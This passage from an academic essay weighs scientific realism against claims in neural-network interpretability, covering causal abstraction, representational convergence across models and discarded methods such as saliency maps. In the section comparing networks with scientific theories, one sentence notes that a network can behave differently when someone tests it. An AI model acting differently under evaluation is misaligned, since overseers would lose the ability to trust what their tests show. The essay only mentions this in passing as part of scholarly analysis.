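A researcher can test whether the network follows the algorithm by running the network on one input and replacing the activations of the second pair's units with their activations from another input.

| Run | Units for the first pair | Units for the second pair | Output | Answer |
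|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Input 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| First input, with the second pair's units from the second input | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm behaves the same way. On the first input, it finds that the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so it outputs "no". If we change the result of the second comparison to "differs", the two results agree and the output becomes "yes".

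An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if this agreement holds for every such change:

*τ*(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after *ω*(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network and *ω*(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The mapping *τ* translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. If we change the network and then translate its state, we must get the same result as when we apply *ω*(*i*) to the algorithm and run it.

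Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and others trained a network on the same task, they found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They found a match after rotating the axes that describe a layer's activations, and DAS searches for rotations of this kind. The researcher now first rewrites the activations in new coordinates, then assigns groups of those coordinates to variables. How much a match shows depends on which new coordinates she is allowed to use.

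### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if researchers may use any reversible rewriting. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network, as long as five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
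- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result covers changes of the kind in the table, which use only values that arise from actual inputs.

The proof constructs a mapping that gives every activation its own code number in every coordinate. This is possible because the inputs are countable, so ordinary runs produce only countably many different activations, while each new coordinate can take uncountably many values. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the whole state of the layer. Patching one coordinate usually produces a combination of codes that never occurs in an ordinary run. Since the mapping can send this combination to any activations not already in use, the proof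 uses ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

The mapping is a lookup table, like the list of conversations in Block's machine, and whoever constructs it has to know what the algorithm would output. The network itself only has to tell inputs apart and be able to produce every output.

The theorem closely parallels Newman's objection that a theory's claims about unobservable things mean only that its predictions are correct and that enough things exist. Under the theorem's more technical assumptions, the claim that a network implements an algorithm likewise means only that its answers are correct and that it has enough neurons. The XOR experiments by Méloux and colleagues had already found many acceptable mappings between small networks and two algorithms. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping always exists if nothing limits its complexity.

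A mapping can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn mappings from examples. They measured how often a patched network gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. On the task with two pairs, a flexible non-linear mapping was nearly perfect at every layer of a trained network and scored over 80% on networks with random weights. But it scored only about 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the four items. Further experiments suggested that the learned mapping was too small for this algorithm, because the network's activations seemed to contain the item.

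Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models of several sizes on the sentences about two names that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. The algorithm answers with the name that has appeared only once, and its one internal variable records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm. The alignment reached 100% for models of every size when their weights were random.

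The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these failing networks, but the experiments suggest that the problem extends to them. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different activations to different inputs, so a flexible mapping has all the information it needs to compute the answer itself. The small trained models scored lower than the random ones, perhaps because training had made this information harder to extract. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a network can do a task, let alone that it uses a particular algorithm.

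### Restricting the mapping

The usual way to avoid this result is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. The claim of shared structure then regains some content, because a linear match can fail. On the task with two pairs, linear mappings did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. The largest Pythia model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's performance, whereas the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start.

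This pattern makes the linear mapping look like the more trustworthy measure. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so even a linear mapping may perform part of the computation itself.

The drawback is the assumption that networks encode variables linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample in small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Each activation encoded a symbol in its direction and the symbol's position in its size, so no rotation could separate the positions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model uses and encodes non-linearly. This supports the assumption somewhat, but less than it seems to, because most of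 the research they cite looked only for linear encodings.

A researcher could instead prefer simple mappings without insisting on linear ones. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, simpler non-linear mappings became good enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the mapping carries information about the network. But nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity when, say, a simple mapping scores 90% and a complex one scores 100%. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which can also learn a task instead of revealing what a network has learned, and never settled it.

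Fixing the mapping before the test is a better safeguard. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its accuracy was low, although similar mappings had done well on new sentences with familiar names. This kind of test can show that a mapping is only a lookup table, even if we don't assume that networks encode variables linearly. But someone has to decide which new inputs make a fair test. A failure is also ambiguous, because the network might follow the algorithm on every name while the fitted mapping works only on some.

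Each restriction has the same role as "is lighter than" in the example of the spoon, the coin and the key. It adds a claim about how networks store information. The structural claim is then worth testing because it could turn out to be false, but the added claim needs its own evidence.

### Does the network use the match?

Another reply is that the network itself determines which relations count. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams applies this idea to world claims. On the account he examines, an internal structure represents an external one partly because the two correspond structurally, which means that internal states can be assigned to external things so that the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things. A standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain,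 each of which is most active at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and rats may use this pattern to plan routes.

Williams cites Newman and accepts that such correspondences are too common to be enough, so he adds two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the internal relation. Slight differences in colour between neurons, for example, might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The second is that the system's success must depend on how good the correspondence is. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

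Language models show some evidence of causal sensitivity. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that some models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector (a list of numbers) to their activations. Adding the same vector while a model was processing "China" pushed the model towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests, more speculatively, that a model might compute the offset between "France" and "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". If so, its processing would respond to a relation between activations and not only to single activations.

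The second condition is harder to test, because a model trained on text could rely on a match with the text instead of the world. Words for similar colours occur in similar sentences, so a model that tracked only the sentences would still arrange its colour words roughly as the colours are arranged. Williams proposes testing cases where the two structures differ. For instance, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher could shift a layer's activations towards the true pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the most common pairs in text, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

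Yida Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two language models. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true position, the models became worse at naming the city's country. But they did not try the rival structure, so the models could have been relying on patterns in text that resemble a map.

The proposed test also requires a decision about what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name capitals, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to identify its task. A model trained only on text has the task of predicting text, although it might represent the world to do so. If developers train it further on people's ratings, and people prefer true answers,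 truth has helped to shape its behaviour and becomes part of its task.

These conditions do restore content, because a correspondence can fail either of them. But they require a theory of what a network's task is, and in the version Williams applies, the task depends on the network's past. The copy of AlphaFold 2 that appears from nowhere would then represent nothing at first, however good its predictions, because no training gave it a task.

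"Use" must also mean use in the network's ordinary processing, or the conditions won't rule out arbitrary mappings. Under the mapping in Sutter and colleagues' proof, changing a variable always changes the output as the algorithm predicts, so showing this effect is not enough. The vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" is better evidence because the models add it without any intervention.

### Separating implementation from explanation

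Philosophers met a similar problem before neural networks became common. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if performing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything performs almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the physical system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it holds even when the mapping must preserve causal relations.

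They accept the conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, because a researcher could, at least in principle, use each such mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

One of their examples is a circuit that compares the first pair of pictures and separately computes the final answer directly from all four. No part of it records whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out from the two values the circuit computes, because the second pair matches exactly when the final answer agrees with the first comparison. A reversible rewriting can therefore turn this circuit into the algorithm that compares both pairs. Under this rewriting, some simple changes to the algorithm require complicated changes to the circuit. For example, to change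 the result of the algorithm's first comparison, a researcher must also rewire the part of the circuit that computes the final answer.

On their account, this circuit implements the algorithm, but the algorithm may still explain its behaviour badly. A good explanation should help people predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning. If a child really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage a version with arrows pointing up and down, once she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, her internal state stood at most for sameness of faces, not for sameness in general.

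A similar test works for language models. Jing Huang and colleagues located the variables that models use in certain tasks and used them to predict whether the models would succeed on altered versions of those tasks. In a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, the price might be in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The predictions worked in some cases where other methods could fail. The method used linear mappings, so its success is also indirect evidence that these mappings pick out something the models rely on.

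This reply restores content to explanations but not to the bare claim that a network implements an algorithm. Successful prediction on new kinds of input is a demanding test because the theorem does not guarantee it. But the standard for a good explanation then depends on what people want to predict. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and expect the right restrictions on mappings to vary with the kind of system and task. A realist who hoped for a single fact about which algorithm a network really uses would have to give up that hope or add an assumption, such as that one mapping fits the network's own workings best.

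The reply also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for comparing pairs on every input except one, where it treats two different pictures as the same. A slightly more complicated algorithm, with an exception for that input, fits the network perfectly and leaves no error to explain. To say that the network misrepresents the pictures, and so keep one of Harding's three criteria, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

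### Structure without labels in the Dallas case

Without the label "Texas", the explanation of the Dallas case is only that the city determines some internal state, which determines the capital. If we let any pattern of activations count as that state, Claude's right answers and its size are almost enough to guarantee that the explanation is true, even if Claude has only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

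The experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is informative because they chose their groups of features in advance and so did not have this freedom. A structural realist can drop the label, but she must still assume that the transcoder's directions are a good way to divide up Claude's activations, because otherwise the arrangement would be too easy to find. Believing in the structure is therefore safer than believing in the label, but no safer than believing in the directions.

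## Does survival across networks and theories show that a finding is real?

Realists trust Fresnel's equations partly because they outlived his theory of the ether. Similarly, a finding about a neural network's internal structure may hold in separately trained networks, or it may outlast the method that researchers first used to support it. How strongly this supports the finding depends on whether a mistaken or accidental one would have survived too.

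### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that different networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato, who compared ordinary experience to shadows on the wall of a cave. On their hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and networks that learn from either gradually recover the world behind them. Huh and colleagues relate this idea to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth.

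Two networks may have different numbers of units, so researchers usually compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures closest to it in a vision model's activations and the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model's activations. If three of the ten match, that picture scores 0.3, and the networks' overall score is the average over the pictures. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

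Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. But the agreement score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that networks converge in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of things that occur together from pairs that do not. With perfect training, the similarity between its representations of *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

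log (*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)))

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If sheep appear in 1% of scenes, grass in 10% and both in 0.8%, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.008/(0.01 × 0.1), or 8. If every scene produces one photograph and one description, and neither loses any information, the ratio is 8 for both. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same similarities.

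Real descriptions do lose information. If writers leave out the grass in three-quarters of the scenes where sheep are standing on it, the ratio in their descriptions falls to about 2. A language network could then be accurate about what people write but less accurate about where sheep live. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and found that more detailed captions increased agreement with vision models. They also arranged colours by how often the colours occur together, once using images and once using text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

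### Translating between embedding spaces

A text embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning, which search systems use to find similar texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from one model's space to another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. Their method, vec2vec, learns to map both models' embeddings into a shared space and from there into either model's space. Training rewards translations that another network cannot distinguish from the target model's own embeddings, that return to the original embedding when translated back, and that preserve the relations between texts.

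To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target space belonged to the same text.

| Translation | Models they were built on | Correct without translation | Correct with vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to E5 | BERT and BERT | 100% | 99% |
| GTR to Granite | T5 and RoBERTa | 0% | 99% |
| CLIP to Granite | CLIP and RoBERTa | Not possible | 72% |
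| GTE to CLIP | BERT and CLIP | Not possible | 0% |

The embeddings of GTE and E5 matched even before translation, probably because both models were built on BERT, an early language model from Google, so their agreement is poor evidence of convergence. The translation from GTR to Granite is much better evidence, because those models had different origins and their embeddings did not already match. Results were much weaker for CLIP, which learned from images as well as text.

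Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. They trained vec2vec on texts from a single collection of questions and answers. On medical records, its accuracy fell to 51% when translating from GTR to Granite and to 1% from GTR to E5. A better translator might be more accurate, so these results do not show that the spaces lack a common structure.

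### How much agreement is left after correction?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why bigger networks can seem more alike than they are. Some similarity measures rise with the number of units, even when the activations are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

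To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the comparison many times. They set the zero point near the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. If that score is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. After the correction, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes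 the contrast harder to interpret.

Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of candidates. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may just be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model might choose a car in the same pose, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) increased the number of candidates to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

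When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1% of candidates instead of the closest ten, the agreement between text and images stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. In a separate test, longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the trend towards greater agreement. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate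 significantly with agreement. But Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their result concerns broad categories and does not address the criticism about details.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". That is fair for broad categories, but the evidence that text and images lead to one shared representation is weak.

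### What causes the agreement?

Agreement among witnesses is weaker evidence if they all read the story in the same newspaper. Similarly, many networks learn from the same websites, have similar designs and train on similar tasks. These shared causes might explain the networks' agreement without any appeal to the world.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied two of these causes. They trained pairs of networks on datasets that overlapped to different degrees. In another experiment, they trained both networks on the same images of coloured shapes and digits but varied the labels. They might train one network to identify the shape and the other to identify the digit, or train both to identify the shape, digit and colour together. More overlap in either data or tasks generally went with more similar representations,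 and overlap in both had the strongest effect.

One weakness of the experiment with labels is that the greater similarity could come partly from a harder task. The networks with the least overlap chose among 8 shapes or 10 digits, while those with complete overlap chose among 800 combinations, and Huh and colleagues expect harder tasks to leave fewer good representations. The experiment with data is limited too, because it varied how many examples the networks shared but not whether the examples came from the same source.

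*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models and found that architecture family predicted their similarity better than training organisation or data source did. Three of the models clearly grouped words on related topics, but only one clearly grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models were picking up which words occur together more than what the words mean.

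Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Training had apparently made them less alike. The difference is less striking given that Usama and Chang used at most 800 problems and models with thousands of units per layer, conditions under which Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated. Still, the result shows that a high CKA score has to be compared with the score for untrained networks.

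Usama and Chang also found more similarity on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If accuracy about the world produced the agreement, we would expect the opposite. Mathematics followed the expected pattern, with similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest this is because arithmetic has few correct methods.

To separate the possible causes, researchers would have to vary each one while holding the others fixed.

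| Possible cause | Useful comparison | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Untrained networks of the same and different designs | Usama and Chang found high similarity without training |
| Shared data | Data from the same source and from separate sources | Li and colleagues varied the overlap within a source |
| Shared task | The same data with different tasks of equal difficulty | Li and colleagues varied the task, but also its difficulty |
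| The world | Records of the same world and of a different one | These studies did not make this comparison |

Simulated worlds would make the last comparison possible. In one world, sheep might usually stand on grass, and in another on sand. Researchers could produce pictures and descriptions of each world, without using the same scene twice, and train separate networks on them. If the structure of the world matters, a vision network and a language network from the same world should agree more than two vision networks from different worlds, at least about sheep. The researchers could also make the descriptions misleading, to see whether the language networks' representations reflect the world or the text. They would need several random seeds for each condition because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, networks that differ only in their seeds have measurably different representations.

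The data and the world partly overlap as explanations of convergence, since photographs and honest descriptions resemble each other partly because of what they depict. Even so, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. It argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another.

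Agreement across networks is even weaker evidence for claims about mechanisms. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that the easiest features may dominate every network's activations, whether or not they matter most to its computations. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether the model's answer was right, then used the probe on other models. Its predictions were correct 66% of the time, barely better than always guessing the more common result (62.9%). Removing the information that the probe used changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers.

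Stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer and check whether the combined network still works. In a 2015 study described by Huh and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi successfully combined a network trained on objects with one trained on scenes. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, so a finding about an early layer is more likely to hold for other vision networks.

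### Explanations that did not last

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes repeated cycles in which interpretability researchers assumed their methods were faithful and later found them inadequate. A pessimist could argue that today's methods will probably prove inadequate too.

The best-known case is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For the function *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so different weights give a different explanation.

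Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or in stages, and compared the maps before and after. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Someone who saw the outline of a bird in such a map might have concluded that the network had recognised the bird, but a random network would have produced much the same outline.

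Other saliency methods did better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to the change in weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defended guided backpropagation, using images that contained two objects and networks that had learned to identify only one of them. Guided backpropagation picked out the object the network had learned to identify, and its maps for random networks looked clearly different. The 2018 result therefore shows that a map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned, but not that the method never works.

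Labels for neurons had a similar problem. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues interpreted BERT's neurons by reading the sentences that activated each one most strongly. A neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Each dataset covered only a small part of English, so the strongest examples were a misleading guide to what the neuron did. Directions that combined many neurons had the same problem. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already warned that saliency maps and the study of single neurons risked "illusory progress" because researchers relied on intuition instead of making claims that could turn out false.

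### What did researchers keep?

Selective realists would ask which parts of these methods lasted.

| Change | What researchers gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight tests of saliency maps | Trusting a map because it looks right | Gradients as a measure of sensitivity to small changes |
| From single neurons to directions | The neuron as the natural unit | The idea that activity along a line shows how strongly a property is present |
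| From chosen directions to learned dictionaries | Having to choose the concept in advance | Features as directions that combine by addition |

The move from neurons to directions kept the older view as a special case. In a layer with four neurons, the third neuron is the direction (0, 0, 1, 0). Claims about neurons with only one meaning therefore remained true, much as Newton's mechanics remains a good approximation at low speeds.

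Researchers could have picked out some of the lasting parts at the time, such as the link between gradients and sensitivity, which is mathematical. The tests that exposed the failures also needed no new theory, since anyone with a saliency method could have tried it on a random network, and anyone who had labelled a neuron could have checked the label on another dataset. But the failures did not show which unit should replace the neuron. Learned dictionaries may be replaced too, since many of their features change with the random seed.

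Some practices have lasted without good evidence that they work. Researchers still label features by looking at the inputs that activate them most, even though this misled them about BERT. Heap and colleagues found that labels for features in random language models can score almost as well as labels in trained ones. Adebayo's test had exposed much the same failure seven years earlier. Looking at examples is quick and easy, which may be enough to explain why the practice survives. The idea that features are directions has much better experimental support, but it would tend to survive anyway because most methods look only for directions.

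### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives offers another reason for doubt. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fit the earlier evidence just as well. Weismann's mistake about hereditary material is one example.

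The pizza algorithm was an alternative of this kind for anyone who had considered only memorisation and the clock. Even a complete search can miss such an alternative. Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit in a tiny network, but they described what the circuits computed in terms of logic gates, so their search left out any mechanism that does not divide into gates. Agreement between networks does not help to find these missing alternatives if every team examines its network with the same concepts.

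The failure of neuron labels does not fit this problem, though, because the alternative was already in print. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and others described networks that spread each concept over many units, and researchers who later gave single neurons simple labels neglected that possibility. Once someone asked, it was also easy to see that a saliency map might mostly reflect the image, not the network. These failures support a narrower worry than Stanford's, that researchers do not test the alternatives they already have.

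### Is the field too young for the induction?

When counting past failures, realists usually exclude immature theories and those that predicted nothing new. By that standard, most of interpretability's discarded methods should not count. People trusted saliency maps and neuron labels largely because they looked sensible, so their failure is more like that of humoral medicine than that of Fresnel's ether. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to emerge, but that our understanding "remains primitive". Interpretability's history is also short, and its failures are hard to count. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM might be two failures or one, since the second method uses the first.

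This reply weakens the induction, but if interpretability is too young for its failures to count against it, optimists can't cite its general record in its favour either. Defenders of a new finding then have to rely on the evidence for that finding. The prediction that Claude would answer "Sacramento" could easily have failed, so its success is a kind of evidence that a convincing saliency map never provided.

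The induction is more persuasive against particular habits than against the whole field. Plausible-looking saliency maps, neurons and sparse autoencoder features have all misled researchers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper classes mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism, since the field aims to find the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour. A researcher with that aim has good reason to distrust any new method until she has tried it on a random network.

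## Where does the comparison with scientific theories fail?

Researchers proposed saliency maps and neuron labels as accounts of networks, much as scientists proposed caloric as an account of heat. But nobody proposed the contents of a trained network or chose them for their simplicity or scope. A network can also behave differently when someone tests it, and developers can retrain it to make it easier to explain. These differences do not all affect the inference from success to mechanism in the same way.

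### Representation without an author

Fresnel could say what the symbols in his equations stood for, but a network's activations have no author who could explain them. Philosophers have therefore looked for criteria for representation that do not require an author. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrowed their three criteria (information, use and possible misrepresentation) from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which also describes how to test for them.

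Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To check that BERT's activations carry information about parts of speech, she can train a probe to distinguish nouns from verbs and test it on new activations. The amount of information is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

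where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the part of speech and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty left once the activations *h* are known. If nouns and verbs are equally common, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe that is right 97% of the time leaves at most about 0.2 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

Harding tests for use by removing this information, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether BERT gets worse at judging grammar. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so she requires the change to reduce the information available to every plausible probe, not just one. Misrepresentation here means the activations lead the later layers to treat "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activations to indicate a noun made BERT accept the sentence, that would support her explanation.

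An error also needs a standard of correctness, which an author's intentions would normally provide. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that learning or selection can provide this standard instead. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it is in error, even though nobody designed it.

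Williams uses frogs to show how a history of selection can fix the standard for success quite precisely. A frog snaps at any small black thing that flies past, but the habit lasted because those things were usually flies, so the frog has failed if it catches something else. Training plays the same role for a network, but the resulting function may not concern the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) considers it hard to find a function that suitably concerns the world in training that only involves predicting text. Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task, so that a pattern represents a property only relative to that task.

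In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects to tying representation to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. Yetman therefore asks whether the information supports robust behaviour, which can include robust failure.

A neural network has no author to explain what its activations are about, so philosophers need a disputed theory of function to say what they represent. This weakens world claims much more than mechanism claims. Whether BERT's judgement depends on a certain pattern is a causal question, which an author's opinion would not settle.

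### Can scientists reason with a network?

Scientists use models to draw conclusions about the things they model. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that generic networks, which make few assumptions about their subject, do not meet the usual conditions for this kind of representation. On most accounts, scientists must interpret parts of a model as standing for parts of its target, but people who use a generic network can accept its prediction without doing so.

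Other philosophers require only that scientists can justify their inferences from a model to its target, whatever the relation between the two. Kareem Khalifa and colleagues list five requirements. Scientists must derive a conclusion from the model, interpret its elements using what they know about the target, show that the interpreted model is relevant to their question, justify their measurements, and have no facts that defeat the conclusion. Kieval thinks that the builders of generic networks can meet the requirements for derivation, relevance and measurement, but not for interpretation. Philosophers could drop the interpretation requirement, but then almost any device that predicts reliably might count as a representation.

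Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that neural networks represent their targets in a similar way to toy models, given a suitable translation. In Thomas Schelling's toy model of segregation, for example, counters move around a checkerboard according to a simple preference about neighbours. The checkerboard looks nothing like a city, but scientists can translate the model's results into the true claim that even weak preferences make a city susceptible to segregation. Kieval replies that scientists who use toy models actually make such translations, whereas those who use generic networks usually have no agreed way of doing so.

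Kieval thinks probes and patching do not fill the gap, because they explain the network rather than what it models. This is a fair objection to using them as a shortcut to facts about proteins or the weather, but the network is the right thing to explain when the claim is about its internal mechanisms. Harding and Kieval are partly discussing different things. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes representation as a state with a function inside a system from representation as a relation between a model and its target. A network could contain many states of the first kind without giving scientists a usable model of anything.

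Kieval's partial remedy is to build knowledge of the subject into the network's design, as DeepMind did when it made AlphaFold 2's estimated distances obey the rules of geometry. Designers then have some reason to expect that training will find real structure, even if they cannot interpret what the network has learned. This reason comes from the design, so it adds to the evidence from the network's success.

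### Training does not have to unify

Scientists usually prefer a theory that covers many facts with few assumptions. Newton's laws, for example, apply to cannonballs, planets and tides. Training a neural network, by contrast, mainly rewards low error. Freeborn argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026) that networks therefore tend to settle on a patchwork of separate solutions that each work for some inputs.

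Training can easily produce patchworks because large networks can fit data in many ways. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can memorise random labels. Training also changes the network in small steps, which tend to produce solutions for particular groups of inputs before a general rule. Once the network gets every training example right, reorganising it would not reduce the error any further.

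Freeborn does not think that patchworks are inevitable. In the modular addition experiments, networks replaced memorised answers with a general method under two conditions. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the task had a simple rule that the network could represent. With weight decay, training minimises

error + *λ* × (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose two versions of a network make no errors on the training sums, but their squared weights add up to 500 and 200. If *λ* is 0.001, their penalties are 0.5 and 0.2, so training favours the second version. Without the penalty, both score zero, so training favours neither.

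A general rule can also be much shorter than a list of answers. At about 5.9 bits per answer, a table of all 3,481 answers modulo 59 takes about 20,500 bits, while a short program for the rule takes far fewer. A task with no such regularity has no comparably short rule to find. Freeborn suggests that how the network receives the numbers may matter too, but the experiments did not test this.

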